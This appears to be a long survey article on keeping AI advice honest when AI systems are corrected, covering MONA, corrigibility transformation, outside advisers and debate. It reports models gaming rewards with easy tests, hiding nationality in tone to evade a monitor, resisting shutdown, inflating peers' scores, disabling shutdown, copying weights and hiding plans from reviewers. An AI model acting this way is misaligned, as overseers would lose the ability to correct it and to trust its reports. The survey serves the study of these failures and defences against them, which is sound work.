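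Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent carrying an ice cream. The short path would give a reward of 10, but someone is standing on it beside a river. The long path gives only 1 because the ice cream melts. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent values the short path as if the person would still be there after a push, so it takes the long one. It still takes the short path if the person falls in by accident. An adviser trained this way could likewise respond when engineers change their minds for other reasons, but have no incentive to change their minds itself.

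The designers still need to know Z_ā, the opinions that the engineers would have had. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how opinions normally develop, or freezing opinions as they were at the start. Carey and colleagues' fix for recommender systems uses freezing, since it rewards the system for the clicks that a user's original opinions predict. Decoupled approval also fits the framework. Its default is another sample from the system's own policy, which is why it is weak against targeted persuasion. If an adviser usually produces arguments for Plan 5, the default will contain them too.

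For a single recommendation, the developer could measure the default by showing the bare list to a separate group of engineers. Over several steps, experiments alone can't generally identify the effect, so the developer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

The researchers' main test of the method used a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Simulated users become more interested in the topics they see, and the researchers marked those interests as delicate. They left users' loyalty to the service unprotected, because a good service may legitimately build it. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time.

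Users' interests still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed those interests somewhat, because users came to like what they saw. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require stability, meaning that influence the AI has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. They consider stability hard to prove. The engineers' opinions may not be stable enough, because a model that has learned a flattering style from human text can mislead the engineers without any incentive to do so.

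The simulation doesn't show how much the method would hinder an adviser, whose purpose is to improve its readers' judgement. If the engineers like Plan 5 before reading anything, a correct explanation of why it fails would change their opinion, but this objective wouldn't reward the adviser for that change. Designers could instead mark only the engineers' preferences as delicate and leave their beliefs about the plans unprotected. Accurate information would then earn reward again, but so would misinformation about what Plan 5 does to the model, which is what the overseers are worried about. The recommenders in this test were small neural networks, not language models, and the users were simulated.

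### Rewarding a forecast instead of an outcome

A model that works for its overseers over several months can also steer them in stages. In March it might write easy tests for retrained models, and in June it might recommend Plan 5, which produces a model that passes them. Each step may look harmless on its own.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, address this kind of behaviour. They call it multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system chooses its action a in situation s to maximise its present reward plus all the later rewards it expects. A system trained with MONA maximises

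r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what happened next. If they think that the March tests are too easy, they give them a low score in March. If they don't notice, the tests may still score well, but the success of Plan 5 in June adds nothing to that score.

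Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes an AI's incentive to control later situations and rewards. The AI still has an incentive to control the present forecast, for instance by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. Like episodic reward, MONA therefore removes only the incentive to influence overseers for the sake of reward on later tasks.

Two of their three experiments trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on tasks with two steps. In one, which closely resembles the engineers' problem, the model wrote test cases for a programming task and then code that had to pass them. A language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole task. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, so the code passed without really solving the task. The model trained with MONA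 earned less of the training reward, but its code did better on good tests that the researchers had held back. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the second step's reward could influence the first step.

The other task was a loan decision. The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model hid nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, that model did much worse, which showed that it relied on the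 hidden signal. The model trained with MONA was unaffected by the change, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

The third experiment used a gridworld, a simulated world of square tiles. An agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera with one box. The agent trained with MONA pushed in a single box, as the designers intended, but agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera.

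These results depend on keeping real outcomes out of the forecast. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the researchers used the result to score the rewritten application. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the frozen copy reacted to that signal. Overseers could easily make the same mistake by waiting to see how engineers respond to a recommendation before scoring it. This would reward whatever produced the response, including manipulation.

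Several ways to produce a forecast fall between these extremes. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers should often predict an action's value themselves. Overseers who want better predictions could use a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward and never mention that the model was cheating.

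*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the gridworld experiment and confirms the difference between MONA and ordinary training. It introduces several ways to learn the approval signal instead of writing it by hand, to begin testing how much dependence on outcomes MONA can tolerate. The paper adds evidence in the toy setting but doesn't test advice to human overseers.

MONA's biggest limitation for the choice among eight plans is that one misleading answer is a single step. The researchers say that MONA cannot solve flattery in individual replies. In their programming task, the model could also cheat in a single step by writing code that recognised the expected tests and returned the stored answers. This is close to the original fault in the engineers' model. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for an overseer to judge accurately and using other methods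 to improve that judgement.

MONA also prevents a system from learning good strategies that its overseers can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that baffled expert players during a 2016 match and later proved brilliant. A system trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it, because nobody would have forecast its value. For the same reason, an adviser might never learn to recommend a repair that works but looks wrong to the engineers. In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they considered the risks still too small to justify its drawbacks.

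### Paying as if updates could be refused

MONA bases its reward on a human forecast. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026; first posted in October 2025) instead uses the system's own forecast, made on the assumption that it can refuse any change to its goal. The method aims to remove the benefit of avoiding correction without changing the rest of the system's behaviour.

In Hudson's example, a gridworld agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request on its way to a target. It could refuse the request, or first detour to a button that prevents such requests. If the designers forbid refusal, the agent has a reason to press the button. If they reward it enough for accepting shutdown, it has a reason to wait on the tile until a request comes.

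Hudson's solution has two parts. The designers first let the agent refuse updates at no cost, which makes the detour a waste of time. Then they pay it for each action as if it had refused, whatever it actually did, and add a small bonus for accepting. The reward is

R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + δ · I(i = 1).

Here a is an ordinary action, such as moving towards the target, and i is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them. Q(s, a_0) is the total reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it took action a and refused updates. I(i = 1) equals 1 if the agent accepts and 0 otherwise, and δ is the bonus. The agent maximises this reward one step at a time.

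The following figures use the settings from Hudson's experiment. Reaching the target is worth 32, each step multiplies that value by 0.95, the tile triggers a shutdown request 90 per cent of the time, and δ is 8. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps, the route with the detour takes 14, and each route counts as a single action.

| Route and response | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
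|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct, accept shutdown | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 15.6 | 23.6 |

Both goals favour going directly, but the original favours refusing shutdown and the transformed goal favours accepting it. Hudson proves that the transformed goal encourages the same ordinary actions as the original, so the agent performs equally well when nobody requests an update. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival and that the world responds in the same way to an agent with either goal.

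In the experiment, small neural networks controlled the agents, and Hudson trained each version 64 times. When only the official shutdown tile was active, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 92 per cent of runs, about as often as the tile signalled it. No other version did so in more than 10 per cent. Agents that couldn't refuse pressed the button in 80 per cent of runs. Agents with the transformed goal reached the target every time when no official shutdown tile was active.

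Results were more mixed in a second gridworld, where agents collected fruit and picking certain unripe fruit prompted an update to their goal. Giving agents a large reward for updates worked almost as well as the transformation, although those agents often ignored nearby ripe fruit to trigger an update. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a plainer account of the method, describes its gridworld results as preliminary evidence. Hudson also gave language models the transformed goal in a prompt, without training them on it, and they tried to avoid shutdown much less often.

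The proof of equal performance doesn't count the work of producing Q. In a realistic task nobody can calculate Q exactly, so part of the system must learn to predict what would follow from each action if the system refused updates. To learn this, the system has to refuse some updates early in training, so developers must build a working way to refuse correction into a system they want to correct. The predictor could also favour actions whose results are easy to predict, a problem familiar from *Joint Scoring Rules*. Hudson suggests adapting its solution, which makes two predictors compete so that neither gains from influencing the choice.

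### When slanting an answer costs nothing

Hudson warns in a footnote that the transformation does not strictly discourage an agent from preventing updates when doing so has no downside for it. The gridworld agent avoids the button because reaching it takes four extra steps. If the button had been on the direct route, pressing it would have taken no extra steps, and the agent would have had no reason to avoid it. Hudson therefore recommends designing update channels so that disrupting them always has at least a small downside for the system.

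An adviser can usually slant its answer without extra effort. Putting Plan 5 first takes no more words than putting it fifth, and "a quick, targeted repair" is no longer than "a repair that leaves the cause in place". Suppose the coding model expects to earn 50 points under its present goal if the engineers choose Plan 5 and 20 if they choose Plan 2. Before the transformation, a slanted answer that secures Plan 5 is worth 30 points more than a plain answer that leads to Plan 2. Afterwards, training values both answers as if the model could refuse retraining, so each is worth 50 points plus the bonus for accepting. This is an improvement, because the model no longer has a selfish reason to slant its advice. But it has no reason to write the plain answer either, so its habits would determine which one it writes.

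In theory, a tiny penalty for slanted advice would break the tie. But the engineers would have to recognise slanted advice to penalise it, and if they could do that, they could correct most of the problem themselves. They can remove some of the free choices, for example by having software list the plans in random order, but they can't do this for every adjective in a long explanation.

A tiny advantage for slanted answers would also break the tie. If the model's original goal includes pleasing the engineers, a flattering answer gets slightly more reward than a plain one, and the transformation preserves that difference because it rewards the same ordinary actions as the original goal. Hudson's method sets the reward after the model chooses an action but before the action takes effect, so an answer can't raise its own score by persuading its readers. But the score comes from a prediction of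 the reward the answer will get. If the model learned to predict this from engineers who liked hearing that the cheap plan was good enough, it will predict a high score for telling them so again.

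## Is it safer to take advice from a different AI than the one being corrected?

The engineers could ask another model which plan to use, instead of training the coding model not to slant advice about its own retraining. The adviser's answer would then not affect its own later reward, because the chosen plan changes the coding model's objective, not the adviser's. An adviser whose only goal is to keep its own objective would therefore have no direct reason to prefer Plan 5.

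The engineers' approval can still shape an outside adviser's advice. If they score its answers, it can learn to please them just as the coding model did, and they still hope the cheap plan will be enough.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) calls a signal deceptive if a person acts on it as though something false were true, and the action benefits the system that sent it. Withholding information counts as a signal. The paper's definition of manipulation also requires a benefit to the system. It treats an untrue answer that doesn't benefit the system as an error. The paper draws this distinction because developers can change what benefits a system but may never eliminate every error. By these definitions, taking advice from a separate AI with no stake in the correction turns some deception into error. That is an improvement, but an adviser that is mistaken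 about Plan 5 can still persuade the engineers to choose it.

### What an outside adviser may still want

An adviser can have a stake in the decision even if nobody plans to retrain it. Suppose that, like the target, it has learned to want tests to pass, whichever model writes the code. Plan 5 would then serve the adviser's aim as well as the target's. The adviser may also expect the decision to set a precedent, because overseers who choose a deep repair for one model may do the same to the next.

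In an earlier example, the coding model stood to gain 30 points if the engineers chose Plan 5 over Plan 2. Let w be the weight that an outside adviser gives to the target's success. Let q be the amount by which choosing Plan 2 now raises the chance of a similar repair to the adviser later. If that repair would also cost the adviser 30 points, its stake in Plan 5 is

(w + q) · 30.

A copy with the same aim has a w close to 1 and gains almost as much as the target. An unrelated model with w = 0 and q = 0.1 has a stake of only 3 points. But an adviser gives up almost nothing by slanting an answer, so even 3 points could be enough to change what it writes. Episodic reward, where it works as intended, brings both w and q to zero.

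### Degrees of separation

The overseers can choose an adviser that is more or less closely related to the target.

| Adviser | What it may share with the target | What the overseers may lose |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy | All its parameters and aims | Its memory of earlier conversations |
| An earlier version | Most of its training, perhaps including the fault | Knowledge of what later training changed |
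| Another model from the same laboratory | Data, training methods and human raters | Familiarity with this particular model |
| Another laboratory's model | Much of the same public text | Confidentiality, or else the adviser's access to records |
| A specialised predictor | The data it learned from | Explanations and new ideas |
| A human expert | The developer's deadlines and hopes | Time and money |

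Consulting a fresh copy of the model helps guard against flattery. If the engineers have spent a week complaining to the model about the schedule, a copy in a new conversation has no record of the complaints that show which answer they want. A fresh copy doesn't guard against self-interest, though, because retraining the model will normally change its copies too.

An earlier version of the model may give much better advice than a copy if the fault appeared late in training. The engineers could, for example, ask a version saved before the model began to detect tests. But they would need to know when the fault began, and a model can acquire an aim well before it behaves badly enough for anyone to notice.

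Models from different laboratories have different parameters and usually different raters, but they learn from overlapping public text. Kenton and colleagues warned in 2021 that developers would soon train models on text that other models had written, by accident if not on purpose. Two AI advisers from different laboratories may therefore have learned the same bad habit from the same text.

The specialised predictor could be the disinterested system that Bengio and colleagues propose, or something much narrower. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) suggest training a forecaster to predict whether a repair will work before anyone runs it. Developers could train it on the results of past repairs, so its reward would not depend on anyone's approval. It would be less reliable on repairs unlike those it was trained on.

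### Do models favour their own work?

An outside adviser will often have to judge text written by a related model, such as a retraining plan drafted by the target. A 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues raised doubts about using models this way. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), the study found that leading language models could recognise their own outputs and favoured them, and that the bias was larger in models that recognised their outputs better. Further training intensified both effects.

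*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that such experiments mistake incompetence for favouritism. In a typical test, a model answers a question, then compares its own answer with a better one from another model. If it prefers its own, researchers record bias. But the model got the question wrong, so it may simply be unable to tell which answer is better.

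Their remedy is a control in which the judge compares the same better answer with a wrong answer from some third model. Let p_own be the probability that the judge votes for its own inferior answer over the better one, and p_other the probability that it votes for the third model's inferior answer over the same better one. The excess preference is

p_own − p_other.

A judge that is equally confused by everybody's mistakes has an average excess of zero.

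Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier studies with this control, including the 2024 one. Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The effect disappeared in the 2024 set-up, which uses summaries of news stories. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average of 47.2 per cent of its vote, but it gave other models' inferior summaries 22.8 points more, so the 47.2 per cent is not evidence of self-preference.

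Some self-preference remained after accounting for the control. On a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4 per cent of its vote, 23.3 points above the control. Larger models still tended to show more bias than smaller ones. This is a bad sign for overseers who want a capable adviser, though the judges in these experiments are much less capable than current systems.

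The engineers could have someone rewrite all eight plans in the same style, so that the adviser is less likely to recognise a related model's writing. The control results also suggest using an adviser that could have designed a good repair itself, because a model seems to judge poorly on tasks it can't do.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also resemble each other because one learned from the other's output. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and test how robust it is.

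A "teacher" model is told to love some animal, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They train a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining replies, leaving out the instruction, and ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" A student whose teacher was told to love cats may name cats far more often than it did before training.

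The effect matters to overseers because they would not find it by inspecting the data. If a related model writes the training data for Plan 2, it could pass on a trait that the plan was supposed to remove. An adviser trained on the target's outputs might also have acquired the target's fault, even if someone had filtered those outputs carefully.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It depended on the settings of LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small addition to a model's parameters and leaves the originals unchanged. A preference for cats transferred best with a small addition, and a preference for eagles with a larger one. When the researchers trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the text before the question. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. At the most favourable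 setting, the trained student mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of its answers when its standard opening instruction was present, but in only 12.9 per cent without it. The researchers found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

This makes accidental transfer look less dangerous than the original result suggested, at least for open-weight models. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't publish details of the training service they used. Nief and colleagues also studied tastes in animals, trees and bands, which are very different from an aim such as passing tests. Keeping the adviser's own writing out of the target's training data would still be prudent, since it takes little effort.

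### Do models protect other models?

A different AI might have no stake in the correction and still be reluctant to recommend it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Potter and colleagues (2026), reports that eight leading models sometimes acted to save another model from being shut down, although nobody had asked them to.

The scenarios involved a fictional AI company. In one, a "critic" model scored 20 pieces of another model's work against a benchmark. The critic had information that the company would retire the other model if the score fell below a threshold, and the researchers had made the work bad enough to fail. In other scenarios, the critic had access to a file that controlled shutdown, or was asked to clear a server that held the other model's parameters. The critic also had information about how well the two models had worked together.

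Critics inflated scores, switched off the shutdown mechanism and copied parameters to other servers. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in 99.7 per cent of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's parameters in up to 97 per cent. Some critics inflated scores only when they didn't believe people were watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task, called the shutdown unethical and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it.

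The results of such experiments can depend heavily on how the prompts are worded. Kahn mentions Google DeepMind research that examined earlier cases of models scheming to save themselves and traced most of that behaviour to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. The behaviour almost vanished without those prompts. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

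*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication on five of the models, supports the main finding but not its exact size. Protection again increased with the quality of the past relationship in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers then re-ran Gemini 3 Flash with their set-up unchanged, and their new results also differed from the originals, perhaps because Google had altered the model.

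The replication also offers evidence about why the models protected another AI. According to Fortune (2026), the original researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The replicators replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, the models protected the human about as strongly as the AI. This counts against AI solidarity and fits the idea that the models have an ordinary reluctance to harm a colleague and act on it where their overseers don't want them to.

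None of the scenarios asked for advice about retraining. A model might treat even a deep repair as kinder than a shutdown, or it might treat Plan 5 as the mildest of eight ways to harm a colleague. Until someone tests this, engineers can reduce the risk by telling the adviser nothing about past dealings with the target, and by leaving out the consequences where the question allows it. For example, they could ask "How often does this code detect a test?" instead of "Should we retrain the model that wrote it?" Some risk would remain even if they hid the relationship, because all seven models Kahn describes gave some protection even to uncooperative partners.

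### Which models repair which at present

Chen and colleagues tested something close to the engineers' situation by having AI systems design repairs for other AI systems. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of failure, including flattery, deception and reward hacking. The models to be repaired were five small open-weight models from other developers, such as Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B.

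For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each researcher read a literature survey, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. The researcher then trained the target for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers could see each other's results before trying again.

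The score on benchmark b was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. If Plan 5 achieved 0.9 on two benchmarks for known tricks and 0 on a third for new ones, its overall score would be 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.6.

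Several checks limited cheating and overfitting. The automated researchers never saw the test questions. A Claude Opus 4.8 monitor read their code and rejected any method that used benchmark data, used a larger model to generate data, or trained the target to imitate the researcher or another frontier model. Methods that significantly damaged the target's general abilities were disqualified. The ban on imitation was meant to ensure that the gains came from the method, but it also blocked the most obvious way for a trait to pass from adviser to target.

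Chen and colleagues then tried the leading methods on a benchmark that the automated researchers didn't know about, and the top method beat the untreated model for all ten failures. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The repaired models behaved better in almost every comparison when they conversed with Petri, an automated auditing tool. But when the automated researchers optimised for a single benchmark, the repair did not generalise. Plan 5 carries the same risk because it addresses only the tricks that engineers have already caught.

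In the first set of experiments, the adviser was well separated from the target but barely separated from its supervisor, because Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and reviewed suspicious records for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these were attempts to resubmit an unchanged model in the hope of a better score by chance, and in a few the researcher hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The true rate could be higher, since a monitor built from the same model may share the researcher's blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their systems were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking one might tamper with the scoring.

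A smaller experiment used an adviser more similar to its target. Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model from the same laboratory. Sonnet 5 could assemble training data but not invent training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65 per cent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The training data for that best version consisted of about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. The experiment used the same kind of audit to choose the best version and to report its score, so some of the 65 per cent may reflect skill at passing that audit.

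Separation also matters when a developer judges how much its models contribute to its own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

Overseers could use such evidence to decide how closely to supervise a model, though it is not advice about a correction. If a company used its own models as raters, they might rate a related model too generously or too strictly, and overseers couldn't tell which from the final figure. The company could survey employees instead, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside evaluator's assessment of an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also objects that the argument it reviewed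 overlooks how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

### Separating the people

Overseers can apply the same idea to themselves. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the person who evaluates a system's behaviour should not be the person who interacts with it. They observe that training on human preferences could penalise manipulative language, but only if the person giving the score has not been manipulated.

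Much manipulation depends on a relationship with a particular listener. Kenton and colleagues list tactics such as charm, guilt, threats to end the conversation and attempts to make people doubt their own judgement. An engineer who has talked with the adviser all afternoon may be relieved that it approves of Plan 5. A colleague who reads the transcript the next morning can see that the adviser complimented the engineer six times and mentioned the plan's main weakness once.

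The judge needs to be independent of the engineer, preferably from another team, because someone on the same late project wants the same good news. The transcript can persuade the judge too, so the engineer could pass on only a list of factual claims to check. But an engineer who already believes the adviser may leave out the doubtful claims.

For the eight plans, one engineer could question the adviser, another could choose the plan from the checked claims, and a third could score the advice for training. This takes more of people's time. The third engineer also wouldn't know what was said in the conversation, so they may penalise a blunt answer that the first engineer had asked for.

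### When the outsider knows less

The coding model may be the best source of information about its own faults, because it may have learned things about its own behaviour that nobody wrote down. An outside adviser can read the same code and training records if the developer shares them, but a company may not want to send that material to a competitor's model.

Even with full access, the outsider depends on evidence that the target produced. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes a related weakness in training on human preferences. Developers build the preference data from the outputs of the model they are trying to correct, so the model can influence its own correction and cause training to amplify the behaviour they wanted to remove. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 74 per cent of the methods used text that the target had generated. A coding model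 that behaves well whenever it detects a test could likewise mislead an honest outsider about what each plan would fix. Its files might even contain instructions that the outsider follows, a failure that Chen and colleagues study as prompt injection.

An older or weaker adviser may not understand a newer model's faults. Sonnet 5's results show that such an adviser can still be useful where good tests exist. But Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. An older adviser will have seen few examples of these failures and has no score to guide it.

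Human experts have the advantage of being unrelated to any model, but they are expensive and did not do especially well in this study. Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours each, while an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans addressed. However, the automated researchers had an advantage because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the humans could not revise the ideas they submitted.

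More separation also doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that both people and AI systems miss, even if no system is trying to sabotage it. Suppose two advisers each have a 10 per cent chance of misjudging Plan 5. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong 1 per cent of the time. If half of each adviser's errors come from something they both learned, such as a popular but mistaken article about retraining, both are wrong about 5.3 per cent of the time. Engineers who saw two systems from different companies agree could easily trust the result too much.

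The engineers can still use what the target knows without letting it recommend a plan. The coding model could list the files where its tricks are likely to be, and the outside adviser could examine those files and a random sample of others. If the model omits the worst files, the random sample gives the engineers some chance of finding out.

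## Does an opposing adviser keep the first one honest?

Two advisers can agree because they share a mistake. Engineers could instead reward the second adviser for finding mistakes in the first one's advice. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to do this, called debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Whatever one system gains, the other loses. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes debate as a method for problems where people find it hard to judge an AI's solution on their own.

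Debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater that makes a false statement faces an opponent that knows about as much as it does and earns reward by exposing the falsehood. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call this claim the central theoretical insight of debate. They add that Irving and his co-authors left open whether people would judge debates well enough.

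Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, stress that debate was originally proposed as a training method. A model debates itself many times, and training makes the winning kinds of argument more common. If honest answers win more often, the model should learn to give them, and developers could then use its answers without holding a debate each time. But the same training rewards anything else that persuades the judge.

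Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, where a single AI tries to convince a judge who may ask it questions. The engineers set up a consultancy when they asked the coding model which plan to use. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) adds a comparison with a judge who answers without help.

### An argument about Plan 5

Suppose Adviser A argues for Plan 5 and Adviser B for Plan 2. A says that Plan 5 removes every method the model uses to detect a test. B replies that Plan 5's training data cover only four methods, and cites a log file in which the model used a fifth, checking the system clock. A answers that the log comes from an old version of the model. B points to the version number at the top of the file, which matches the current model. An engineer opens the file, confirms the match and sides with B on this point.

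The engineer didn't have to understand how the model works or read the other logs. If A had been the only adviser, it could have described the four methods accurately and left out the fifth, whereas B had a reason to mention it. But B has shown only that Plan 5 is incomplete. Plan 2 might be no better, so the engineer should make B defend its own plan too.

Debate can also reduce a large question to a small one. Suppose A claims that 12 of 1,024 test records show the model detecting a test, when the true number is 90. B challenges the claim, so A must say how many of the 12 are in each half of the records. At least one of A's two numbers must be wrong, and B picks a half with a wrong number to split again. After ten splits, A is making a false claim about a single record, which the engineer can check by reading it.

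Computer scientists have a formal version of this argument. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the result that a judge with limited computing time can use debate to answer any question in a class called PSPACE, if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them directly would take impossibly long.

### Arguments too tangled to check

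Splitting the records works because B can always tell which half contains the error. But A might argue for Plan 5 in 100 technical steps that include an error neither adviser can find in a reasonable time. B can then say only that there is a mistake somewhere. The engineer checks a few steps, finds nothing wrong and sides with A. Researchers call arguments like A's obfuscated arguments.

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which an honest debater needs only modest computation to win, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more. Their 2025 paper, *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, addresses tangled arguments with a protocol in which one AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The estimator can therefore express doubt about an argument without locating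 the mistake.

If the estimator gives each of A's 100 steps a 99 per cent chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The engineer therefore shouldn't accept the argument, even though each step looks sound. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance would be about 90 per cent. Few people or models could reliably tell 99 per cent from 99.9 per cent, so the protocol's guarantee has to assume stability, meaning that such small differences don't change the conclusion.

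In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report the first end-to-end test of this protocol with trained language models, on reasoning tasks with long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but they describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives. The protocol therefore still lacks good experimental support.

### Judges who make predictable mistakes

A debater can also win by exploiting errors that the judge makes consistently, which researchers call judge hacking. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

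Suppose an engineer misjudges 5 per cent of technical claims, always in the same way. This would rarely matter if the claims came up at random, but a debater that can predict the mistakes can steer the debate towards one. If there are 20 possible lines of argument, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reaching a misjudged claim, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The opponent can object, but that won't help if the engineer misjudges the objection too. For the eight plans, the engineer might wrongly believe that a trick no longer seen in testing has gone.

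A judge's average accuracy can hide this weakness, so the choice of measure matters. Kovařík and Carey propose measuring the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes an "agent score difference", which measures how much better an AI does by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge. A debate design could produce mostly correct verdicts and still score poorly on either measure when the question is about Plan 5.

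Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a jury of varied judges might reduce the risk, because the same argument would have to mislead people or models with different blind spots.

### What people gain from hearing both sides

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued both sides in a debate, or one randomly chosen side in a consultancy, and could cite sources. The judges could ask questions during the three rounds, and each task took about 11 minutes. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

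Carro and colleagues chose questions on subjects their participants were unlikely to know much about, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across five experiments, which also covered consultancy and group discussion.

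| Study | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both studies favour debate. The improvement Carro and colleagues found is less impressive than it looks, because people in the debate condition started below 50 per cent on two-answer questions. Tossing a coin for their second answer would be expected to bring them up to 50.

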